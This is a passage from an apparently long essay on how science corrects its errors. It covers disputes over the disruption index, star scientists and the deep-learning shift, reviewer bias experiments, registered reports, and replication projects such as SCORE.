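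Suppose the same paper had also cited a well-known statistics textbook, and that 90 further papers on unrelated subjects cite this textbook but not the paper on soil bacteria. The group *k* grows from 2 to 92 and the index falls to 4/100, or 0.04. The paper now looks a tenth as disruptive, although the discovery and its readers are the same. If a database loses the reference list, *j* and *k* are both zero and the index takes its highest possible value, 1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that databases contain a substantial number of papers with missing references, which may be enough to bias research on disruption.

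In defence of the index, *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) argues that the score mostly depends on whether a paper displaces the most famous work it cites, and that the length of the reference list stops mattering once one allows for this. In the example, the textbook lowers the score because it is famous, and ten obscure references would have had little effect. This explains the arithmetic well, but a statistics textbook does not compete with a paper on soil bacteria, so failing to displace it is no evidence of how original the paper is. The argument was still going on in November 2026, when *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) described a dispute over an alternative index that critics had proposed. Defenders of the original index replied that the alternative was also strongly related to the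 length of the reference list, but in the opposite direction.

A more basic objection is that scientists have many reasons to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, looked at millions of citations that the index counts as disruptive. In about 74 per cent of them, the citing paper mentioned neither the work behind the cited paper nor the work that later built on it. These citations tended to go to reviews, software, instruments and other things that researchers use without caring about their history. A biologist who cites a computer program for aligning DNA sequences has not abandoned an old theory. Evans also co-wrote the study of ageing scientists, so he has no wish to discredit it.

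### What the critics of the ageing study found

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, examine the paper by Cui's group in detail. They point out that a paper can get a positive disruption score from only three later papers, two that cite it without its references and one that cites it with them, so a positive score is not enough to show a scientific revolution.

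Larrègue and Gingras also recalculated the ranking of countries. Cui's group had reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States. In the same data, the two most disruptive countries are Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of papers had a positive disruption score, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. China had 26.9 per cent and came 66th, although scientists in all three countries had been publishing for between five and six years on average. Larrègue and Gingras think that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may cite differently, for instance by replacing international references with local ones.

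This is a convincing argument against comparing countries by the index. It is a weaker argument against comparing one scientist's early and late papers, because most people stay in the same field and many in the same country. That comparison has a different weakness, because late papers are also more recent, and *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many studies in which papers in general became less disruptive over the decades. Databases are also more likely to miss the references of older papers, which makes early work look more disruptive. Ranking each paper only against others from the same year would remove much of this problem, but it would not correct for any difference between beginners and senior scientists in how many references they include.

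Larrègue and Gingras disagree most strongly with the study's claim about retirement. Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. In another difference-in-differences comparison, with British papers as the control, Cui's group concluded that the end of this rule had caused American scientists to cite older literature. The gap they found was about four months and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999.

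Larrègue and Gingras object that references have been getting older for a century, but the comparison is designed to subtract any trend the two countries share. Their other findings are harder to answer. In the data that Cui's group used, the gap between the countries began to open around 1989, five years before the rule ended. In another large database, the Web of Science, the average reference age from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in American papers and 9.9 in British ones. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet their papers are no more disruptive than American ones.

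The rule was probably too small a change to have a large effect. Nintil quotes an estimate by David Blau and Bruce Weinberg that falling retirement rates account for only 8 per cent of the rise in American scientists' average age since 1993. Most of the rise came from the large generation born after the Second World War growing older.

Even if the disruption index is sound, age does not affect all scientists equally. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and measured how quickly each moved into new fields as they published more. With ten times as many papers, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had worked in about five times as many fields, and the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi in fewer than twice as many. Disruption fell with age in every group, but the scientists who ranged most widely were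 about as disruptive late in their careers as the most specialised were at the start. The wide-ranging scientists also published fewer papers. These results share the faults of the index, but those faults do not obviously explain why moving between fields should make so much difference.

### When the old methods stopped working

Azoulay and colleagues showed that outsiders get an opportunity when a star scientist dies. Bao and colleagues studied a case in which established researchers lost their advantage while they were still working. In 2012 a program called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs with far fewer errors than its competitors. It used deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Most machine learning researchers had thought such networks impractical and theoretically inelegant, and preferred other statistical methods.

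*Citations Are Late* (2026) traces a very fast change in computer vision research. The older approach relied on people to design the visual features a program should look for. Papers using such features fell from 45 per cent of the total in 2010 to 1 per cent in 2019, while papers using the deep networks that replaced them rose from nothing to about 79 per cent.

The arrival of newcomers cannot explain this change by itself. If researchers had kept publishing as many papers with the old methods as in 2010, the field would have had to grow 45-fold in nine years for the share of those papers to fall to 1 per cent. Retirement does not explain the fall either, because most careers last much longer than nine years. Many researchers must have switched methods or stopped publishing in the field.

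Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. They used a language model to score how similar each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. A high score meant that the researcher had persisted with familiar work. Researchers who had been successful before, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly.

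Persistence had no clear relation to citations before 2013. Afterwards, a researcher whose persistence score was ten points higher in a given year had papers that ranked one or two percentage points lower in citations among those at the same conference, but published about 0.3 more papers that year. Continuing with familiar work was therefore reasonable, since it kept up a steady output, which a university that counted papers would have rewarded.

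The penalty was small. Persistence, past success and the researcher's collaborators together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in citations. A researcher whose topic was losing popularity might also have lost readers anyway, although Bao and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they allowed for this. The sample includes only papers at the two conferences, so it cannot show what became of people who left. Like the study of dead stars, this study measures citations, not whether results were correct. Machine learning does, however, have unusually clear tests of whether a method works, because a researcher can run the rival program and count its mistakes.

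The institutions also changed, at different speeds. In 2013 supporters of deep learning, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, founded their own conference, ICLR. Bao and colleagues compared the topics of 5,163 ICLR papers with those of papers at NeurIPS and ICML, and found that the two older conferences steadily became more like ICLR. They did not measure funding, but they cite research in which grant panels gave lower scores to unfamiliar proposals. Scientists who switch early may therefore find a conference that accepts their paper before they find a funder for the next one.

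Starting a rival conference is cheap in computer science, where many researchers need little more than computers and can show a result by running a program. Biologists who wanted to challenge Herskowitz would have needed a laboratory, and surgeons who doubted Halsted needed hospitals to let them operate differently. Newcomers probably have to wait longer when they depend on established members of their field for equipment or patients.

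### How much of Planck's principle survives

Planck's remark makes two claims, one about conversion and one about who brings in new ideas. The first is mostly wrong when the new theory is well supported. Older scientists were somewhat less likely to accept evolution, but in geology they were more likely to accept the new theory, and computer vision changed its methods in less than a third of a career. The philosopher K. Brad Wray, quoted by Hektoen International, calls the principle "a myth". That goes a little too far, because some scientists did hold out, and those who resisted Darwin tended to be older, but fields did not have to wait for them to die before accepting new ideas.

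The claim about new ideas is better supported if it is about eminence rather than age. A dominant scientist can discourage others from trying a different approach, and more of them try it when that scientist is gone. The people who benefit need not be young. According to Hektoen International, scientists who made revolutionary discoveries were 38 on average. According to Nintil, scientists whose Nobel-winning research was published since 1995 were 44 on average when they did it.

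This distinction matters for correcting errors sooner. Making all scientists retire at 65 would remove many who obstruct no one and leave the formidable 50-year-olds in place. It would make more sense to give outsiders grants that a subfield's leading figures do not judge, although none of these studies tested that.

No study has yet measured how a star scientist's death affects a false belief. Researchers could compare how long claims lasted after experiments refuted them, depending on whether their best-known defender had died or was still working. If the two times were similar, the deaths of star scientists would make room for new research but do little to remove old mistakes.

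## Experiments and self-reports on the career costs of correcting errors

Everyone in a field gains when a published error is corrected, but most of the burden falls on the person who corrects it. Testing a colleague's doubtful claim can take months that could go to new research, and scientists who doubt their own published claims can keep quiet. Smaldino and McElreath assumed in their model that careers depend on publishing positive results, and Azoulay and colleagues inferred from publication records that leading scientists deter outsiders. Other researchers have studied the burden more directly, by sending reviewers altered papers and by asking scientists about their own mistakes.

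### How reviewers treat unwelcome results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested how reviewers respond to results they dislike. He sent a short paper to 75 people who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists often used rewards to change behaviour, but critics had recently argued that a child who gets prizes for an activity may lose interest in it once the prizes stop.

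The paper described an invented experiment on this question, with preschool children, puzzles and toy prizes. Some reviewers read a version in which the rewarded children stayed interested, which suited behaviourists. Others read a version with the labels on two curves swapped, so that the rewards seemed to do harm. A third group saw no results. The last two groups saw ambiguous results, each with a discussion that favoured a different side.

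Mahoney received 67 reviews. He did not report rejection rates, but scored each recommendation from 0 (reject) to 6 (accept), and used the same range for ratings of the methods:

| Version of the paper | Average rating of methods | Average recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Results go against behaviourism | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 |
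| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 |

All five versions described the same methods and contained the same accidental mistake: eight children were divided into groups of three. Three of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results noticed the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones.

Reviewers can reasonably examine a surprising result more closely, because a result that contradicts a well-supported theory is more likely to come from a hidden flaw. But if they are less careful with results they like, they will let through more of the errors that support the accepted view, and the published evidence will look more unanimous than it should.

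Mahoney's experiment was small and used reviewers from a single journal with a firm editorial viewpoint. He inferred their beliefs from their connection to the journal. Agreement between reviewers on whether to publish was only 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they had predicted 0.72. An author's chance of publication therefore depended heavily on who reviewed the paper.

A larger experiment found a similar preference in medicine. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a team led by Gwendolyn Emerson had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess a clinical trial written up in two versions, one with a difference between the treatments and one without. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with a difference, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it. The preference may be weaker than these experiments suggest, since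 Discover Magazine reports that a more recent study, which also used dummy submissions, found a smaller effect than earlier studies generally did.

### How much the author's name matters

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues varied the author's name instead of the results. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. They had not posted it online, so reviewers could not look up its authors. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports.

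The fairest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any name. The manuscript they then received named Smith, Inoua or nobody:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

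If a journal picked two of these reviewers at random and proceeded only if neither recommended rejection, the paper would pass 60 per cent of the time under Smith's name and 12 per cent under Inoua's.

Reviewers thought that the data supported the conclusions better when Smith's name was on the paper, even though they had the data and the conclusions in front of them. A reviewer could argue that the name is evidence, because a Nobel laureate's papers are usually good, but that might only justify giving Smith the benefit of the doubt on points a reviewer cannot check. Reviewers with many citations of their own showed no sign of being less influenced by the name.

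The experiment used one paper at one journal, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Inoua's disadvantage also shrank when the invitation to review named the author, because the people who still accepted gave milder reviews. The difference from anonymous review was then no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

The paper did not criticise anybody, so the experiment did not test how reviewers treat an unknown scientist who challenges a famous result. Such a scientist could face both biases. Anonymous review should reduce one of them, but a voluntary policy may not. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes a study of 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged authors to remove their names. More prominent first authors were less likely to do so. If that pattern becomes common, reviewers can guess that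 an anonymous author is not famous.

### Scientists who lost faith in their own findings

Authors know things about their studies that reviewers cannot see, such as which analyses they tried and discarded, so they can often correct an error more easily than anyone else. Rohrer and colleagues started the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which produced the 13 public statements from psychologists, to make such self-correction more normal. They did so after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses" she had helped to report. They accepted only statements from authors who took responsibility for a mistake, which excluded anyone whose only reason for doubt was that others had failed to replicate the work.

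Seven of the 13 statements described flexible analysis, five described errors such as a faulty program or a wrong statistical model, and four described conclusions that the data could not support (some gave more than one reason). In a study of extraverts, Richard Lucas had left out participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation convincing, but says the researchers would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted. Mahoney's reviewers had been selective in the same way about when they looked for mistakes.

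Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14 per cent were unsure whether they had. Just over half of those who had lost confidence put it down mainly to questionable practices such as selective reporting. They had made their doubts public in only 17 per cent of cases, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that readers of the original would not necessarily see. The others gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and could choose several:

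| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish the doubts | 25% |
| Unsure how to explain them | 25% |
| Worry about how others would react | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation is the least common reason, although people may find it easier to admit to uncertainty than to fear. The most common reason, uncertainty, also involves a double standard. Many of these findings had entered the literature based on one statistically significant result, yet the researchers wanted to be surer than that before expressing doubt. A scientist who is only 40 per cent confident in a published claim could help others by saying so.

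The survey cannot show how common such doubts are across science. Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, several of them for psychologists, and people who had doubts about their work may have been more willing to answer.

Even a confident author has practical reasons to stay silent. Rohrer and colleagues point out that correcting a paper takes time away from new research, and that peers are less likely to count a correction as a contribution. Journals often delay corrections, and readers associate retraction with fraud. Rohrer and colleagues suggest a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", for honest authors who retract their own work. Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, contrasts scientific publishing with software, where programmers expect bugs and fix them in the next version. The contrast is fair, though the essay offers no data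 on how scientists would behave if papers worked that way.

### What admitting an error does to a reputation

Scientists may fear the consequences of admitting an error more than they need to. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a finding and had reported this in print and on a blog. About half imagined the finding was their own and predicted what colleagues would think of them. The rest imagined it was somebody else's and said what they would think of that person. In some versions the original scientist admitted the mistake, and in others they still believed in the effect.

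Fetterman and Sassenberg measured the damage to a scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants expected damage of 2.87 if the finding was their own, but only 2.24 if it was another scientist's. They judged other scientists less harshly for conceding (2.09) than for refusing to concede (2.38), but expected conceding to make almost no difference in their own case.

One weakness is that the study compares what people expect from others with what they say about themselves. Respondents may have described themselves as more forgiving than they are, in which case the scientists who feared for their reputations were right. Many participants also came from Twitter, and about half placed themselves one step from the "hardcore replicator" end of a five-point scale. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* takes the fears more seriously. It suggests they may be well founded, citing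 a survey in which Americans rated an imaginary researcher before and after a failed replication.

The study's advice also applies only to some scientists. In every version, the failed replication was already public, so the scientist had to choose between conceding and looking stubborn. Most of the people in Rohrer's survey could say nothing, and nobody would think less of them. Conceding may well be the best response once someone else has exposed an error, but that gives scientists little reason to expose their own. A stronger test would compare the later jobs and grants of scientists who volunteered a correction with those of similar colleagues who did not.

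### Obstacles for authors, journals and funders

Ioannidis listed the main obstacles to self-correction that researchers had documented in psychology. He did not sort them by who faces them, but most belong to authors or journals:

| Who | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Authors | They adjust their analyses until something is significant, misreport results and occasionally invent data. Their studies are often too small. They seldom share data or replicate other people's work. |
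| Journals | They prefer positive results, and their editors and reviewers undervalue replications. |
| Funders | Companies may choose comparisons that favour their products. Funding agencies may reward spectacular claims. |

The entries for funders come from elsewhere in his article. He makes the point about funding agencies by satirically describing a planet where researchers get more money for more extravagant claims and regard replication as work for idiots. He thinks companies are a smaller problem in psychology than in medicine, because psychologists are mostly biased towards their own theories.

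These obstacles reinforce one another. Researchers who expect journals to reject replications will not do them, and editors can then say they rarely receive any. Ioannidis cites a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900, in which only about 1 per cent of papers were replications. Fewer than half of those were by researchers unconnected to the original authors. He estimated that about 53 per cent of psychology's positive findings were false and had never faced a replication, and that replications had exposed at most another 1 per cent as false. The 53 per cent estimate, unlike the shortage of replications, depends on his assumption that only one in ten of the effects psychologists look for exists.

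### Accepting papers before the results are known

Mahoney's reviewers liked the paper without results as much as the one with welcome results. He suggested that journals ask reviewers to judge a study's question and methods before seeing its results. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* adopted such a system, called registered reports. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, researchers submit their plan before collecting data. If reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. More than 300 journals now offer the format, and Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines* reports that *Nature* has joined them.

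Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

One objection is that authors choose the format. Researchers who expect a negative result or doubt the claim they are testing have the most to gain from guaranteed publication. They would find fewer positive results even if the format did not change how anyone worked.

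This could explain why as few as 44 per cent of registered reports had positive results, but not why 96 per cent of ordinary papers did. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, with a power of 80 per cent they would get positive results only 80 per cent of the time, and Ioannidis quotes an estimate that the average power in psychology is 35 per cent. So authors or journals must be filtering the results of ordinary papers, or authors must be adjusting their analyses or hypotheses to fit. But psychology may be an extreme case. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, published in May 2026, examined 2,006 papers in sports science. Only a tenth had a plan registered in advance, yet among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results supported it just 55.5 per cent of the time.

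Parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy, offers an unusual check on bias, because if no such powers exist, about 5 per cent of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early papers in the field, found that 8.4 per cent of the tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4 per cent in other papers. The lower figure is close enough to 5 per cent to be chance. *Study preregistration*, a related analysis from May 2026, found that studies with a registered plan but no journal's promise to publish the results supported 16 per cent of their hypotheses, against 47 per cent in studies without a registered plan. Sceptics would conclude that registering a plan removes much of the bias but perhaps not all of it.

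*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, many by the same authors or from the same journals. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and no less creative, which counts against the worry that the format makes research dull.

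Matching does not solve the problem that authors choose the format, because an author may save the most careful studies for registered reports. Courtney Soderberg, who co-led the rating study, says in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* that only a randomised trial would be a stronger test. The US National Science Foundation has funded such a trial, according to a grant notice on HigherGov.

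### When it pays to overturn a famous result

Competition also gives scientists a reason to look for other people's mistakes. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel prize for showing that most doctors were wrong about ulcers. On this view, ambitious rivals will expose scientists' errors, so science does not need scientists modest enough to confess their own.

Ioannidis notes that in certain fields refutations are attractive to publish when the original claim drew a lot of attention and the test is quick and easy. He calls this the Proteus phenomenon. For example, a laboratory that already has the DNA samples can quickly check a rival's claim that a gene is linked to a disease. Most psychology experiments take more work, and he suspects psychologists often decide that trying to refute a claim would bring them only trouble.

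In simple terms, testing a claim pays if:

chance the claim is wrong × chance of publishing the refutation × value of the refutation > value of the research given up

Suppose a laboratory produces one ordinary paper every six months. Refuting a famous claim is worth as much to its career as three ordinary papers, refuting an obscure claim is worth half a paper, and confirming either is worth nothing. Each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. The chances of publication are the 60 and 12 per cent from the example with two reviewers:

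| Claim | Time to test it | Chance of publishing | Expected gain, in papers | Cost, in papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1 month | 60% | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Famous | 2 years | 60% | 0.90 | 4.00 |
| Obscure | 1 month | 60% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Famous | 1 month | 12% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Only a quick test of a famous claim, done by a well-known author, is clearly worthwhile. An unknown author can improve the odds of publication by trying another journal after a rejection, but this takes more time. Testing a claim also takes less extra work for a scientist who wants to build on it and has to repeat the experiment anyway. But most published claims are obscure, so rivalry leaves most errors uncorrected. Rivalry can also fail when the claim is famous. Grete Hermann found the gap in von Neumann's argument, but hardly any physicists cited her.

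Rewarding researchers only for refutations also encourages bad refutations. A study with 35 per cent power will miss a real effect 65 per cent of the time, so an ambitious critic can "refute" many true claims by running small, cheap experiments. Ioannidis warns that a failed replication needs as much scrutiny as the original. Registered reports reduce the temptation because researchers can publish a replication whether it succeeds or fails, but the replication still needs funding.

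## Large replication projects and the amount of error they find

A single scientist has little reason to spend months repeating a colleague's study, but since the early 2010s large groups of researchers have shared the work. In the best-known early project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recounts that 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the replications did, and the replications' effects were on average about half as large as the originals. A later project repeated laboratory experiments in cancer biology. Of 97 positive effects, 40 per cent replicated, and the median effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original.

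The largest project so far is SCORE, short for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence. DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for it because it wanted software that could predict which social science claims were reliable. The researchers needed real replications to test the predictions. The project involved 865 researchers, and the main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

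### How a replication project works

Researchers who choose studies they already distrust will find more failures than is typical, so measuring a failure rate requires a random sample. SCORE drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. The selection from those 1,500 was not random, because it depended on finding teams with the skills, interest and money to repeat each study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams started replications for 198 papers and finished them for 164. Psychology supplied a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of those with finished replications.

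Researchers must next decide how many participants to recruit. If an original result only just reached the 5 per cent significance threshold, a replication of the same size has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching it too, even if the original estimate of the effect is exactly right. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, advise researchers to aim for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect half to two-thirds as large as the original. For a borderline result, that takes six to ten times as many participants as the original study.

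The researchers also agree on a method before anyone sees the results. Each SCORE team wrote a plan, using the original materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including one of the original authors if any was willing, and the team then registered it. An author who has approved the plan will find it harder to blame the method afterwards. Some decisions still require judgement. If a 2009 study showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a team repeating it ten years later has to decide whether to show Obama or the current president, which depends on whether the original claim was about Obama or about presidents.

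Finally, the researchers decide what will count as success. The usual standard is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

### What SCORE found

By the usual standard, 151 of 274 claims (55.1 per cent) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and when Tyner's team weighted every paper equally, the rate was 49.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 43.8 to 54.7). About 40 per cent of the papers showed no significant effect in the replication, and nearly 10 per cent showed one in the opposite direction. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce a significant result in the wrong direction only about 2.5 per cent of the time, so some of the reversals probably have another cause, such as a difference between the two groups of people or a mistake in one of the studies.

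The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of the differences between people that an effect explains, so for a typical effect this share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

| Field | Papers | Replicated | Median original effect | Median replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
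| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The differences in replication rates between fields could easily be due to chance. One more failed replication in education would have lowered its rate by almost 8 percentage points. Still, the table makes it hard to argue that psychology, which has received most of the bad publicity, is worse than neighbouring fields.

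The overall rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner's team applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. In an invented example, an original study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30, and a replication with 600 people finds 0.05. The second result is not significant, so the replication has failed by the usual standard. But pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.09, which is significant, so by that standard the replication has succeeded. Pooling gave SCORE's highest figure. It is a generous test because it includes the original result, which the journal may have published only because it was positive.

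Suppose the replication had instead found 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.20. This result is statistically significant, so it passes the usual test. But the interval excludes the original 0.30, so the result fails a test that requires the two estimates to agree. Tests like this gave SCORE's lowest figures.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to treating all 13 as equally good and taking the median. He argues, sensibly, that the original researchers usually claimed that an effect exists and that it is about a certain size, so a replication should check those two things. On those two tests, about half of the effects showed up again, and most were much smaller than the original studies reported.

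### Checking the old data

Two companion studies tested papers without collecting new data. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, and robust if other reasonable analyses of that data give a similar result.

To reproduce a paper's results, researchers first need its data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only about a quarter. The share was 54 per cent in political science and 3 per cent in education. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the team tested 143 papers and reproduced the published figures exactly for 54 per cent of them and at least approximately, with effects within 15 per cent of those reported,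 for 74 per cent. These rates were 77 and 91 per cent when authors had shared both data and code, but 11 and 38 per cent when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of the failures with rebuilt datasets may be due to vague descriptions rather than wrong results.

To test how much results depend on the choice of method, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the same claim from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Only 34 per cent found an effect of nearly the same size as the original. A reader of an ordinary paper sees only one analysis, and so cannot tell how much the result depends on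 the choice of method.

Newer papers may be more reproducible. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues checked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code, and reproduced more than 85 per cent of the claims. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, compares this with SCORE's 54 per cent and sees a huge improvement. But if rough matches count, the 85 per cent is no better than SCORE's results for papers whose authors had shared everything. The reforms have probably helped mostly by getting more authors to share.

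### Why a failed replication is not a refutation

A replication can fail by chance even when the original claim is true. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6 per cent to detect an effect as large as the original one, but they were more likely to miss a smaller effect. The median replication had 545 participants or other units of study, and a study of that size will miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35 per cent of the time.

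The effects reported in original studies tend to be too large because replication projects select positive results. Suppose the true correlation is 0.15 and the original researchers studied 100 people. With that sample, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the effect. A replication that finds 0.15 will seem to show a decline, although the effect is real and hasn't changed.

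A replication may also fail because the replicators made a mistake or because the conditions differed. A message that persuaded students in 2010 may bore them in 2020, or an experiment may work in one country and not in another. Defenders of a failed finding often argue that conditions differed, and sometimes they are right. Their argument is more convincing if they say which condition mattered and show that the effect returns when they restore it.

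A failed replication is still strong evidence against a claim. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate based on the 2015 psychology project, in which the typical hypothesis had a 56 per cent chance of being true before the replication. A success raised this to 98 per cent and a failure lowered it to 6 per cent. By Bayes's rule, a failure divided the odds by about 20. If other evidence had made a claim 95 per cent probable, the same failure would lower that to about 50 per cent, and the reasonable response would be to run another study.

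A successful replication does not prove a claim either. Researchers who share a faulty method can repeat one another's mistakes, as biologists did when they counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46.

### Are the rates too gloomy or too kind?

Some critics think replication projects make science look worse than it is. Holzmeister and colleagues, several of whom have run such projects, think that the 2015 project recruited too few participants and that its replication rate of 36 per cent is probably an underestimate. In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, the psychologist Mark Rubin asks how anyone can call a rate low without knowing what it should be. Researchers could get close to 100 per cent by testing only what everybody already knows. He also points out that scientists forecasting the results of replication projects expect about 63 per cent of studies to replicate,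 and about 50 per cent do. He doubts that a gap of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis, and suggests teaching people to expect 50 per cent.

Rubin is right that nobody knows the best rate, and a field that explores bold ideas should expect many failures. But readers who lowered their expectations still would not know which half of the findings to believe. A high rate of false leads does great harm only if the field leaves them in the textbooks instead of soon labeling them as false.

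Other critics think the rates understate the problem. Saunders considers the fall in effect sizes more alarming than the headline rate, because a government that plans a programme around a correlation of 0.25 will be badly disappointed if it turns out to be 0.10. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out that replications often have larger samples than the originals, which makes them more likely to succeed than replications of the same size. Most projects also copy the original design, so if the design exaggerates the effect, the replication will too.

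Replication also doesn't test whether the authors described their finding honestly. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* describes a project that repeated studies from 12 randomly chosen recent papers. Ten mostly or completely replicated. If only half of such papers held up, ten or more of the 12 would replicate about one time in fifty, so psychology's leading journals may well have improved. But eight of the 12 papers contained errors or unclear descriptions, seven made their findings seem more important than they were, and only two had neither problem.

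### What this means for self-correction

When SCORE began in 2019, the papers in its sample were between one and ten years old, and little or nothing in the literature marked them as doubtful. Their ages don't measure time to correction, which starts with the first good contrary evidence, and for many of these claims that was probably SCORE's own replication. Historians who date an error from its first refutation leave out the additional delay before anyone checks the claim.

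Scientists may have privately doubted some of the claims. SCORE used two methods to ask people which studies would replicate, and their predictions were right 76 per cent of the time with one method and 78 per cent with the other. The three automated systems built for the programme did not predict reliably. If people can often spot a weak finding by reading about it, much of the correction that Peterson and Panofsky call organic may already have happened, at least among insiders.

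One could count SCORE as evidence for self-correction, since scientists did the checking and published unflattering results about their own fields. It was a very labor-intensive way to correct errors, however. Hundreds of researchers needed about seven years to replicate findings from 164 papers, while scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other works a year, according to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*. Such projects are better suited to estimating how much error there is than to removing it. Holzmeister and colleagues complain that large projects even hide corrections, because readers remember the overall percentage and never hear about the individual studies. They want each replication published separately and linked to the original paper.

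The US National Institutes of Health plans to pay for replications of key ideas and to start a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, told Zimmer that more places to publish replications will not make universities value replications when they hire. Smaldino and McElreath's model supports his point, because in it methods spread when they help the careers of the scientists who use them.

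### How often anyone checks

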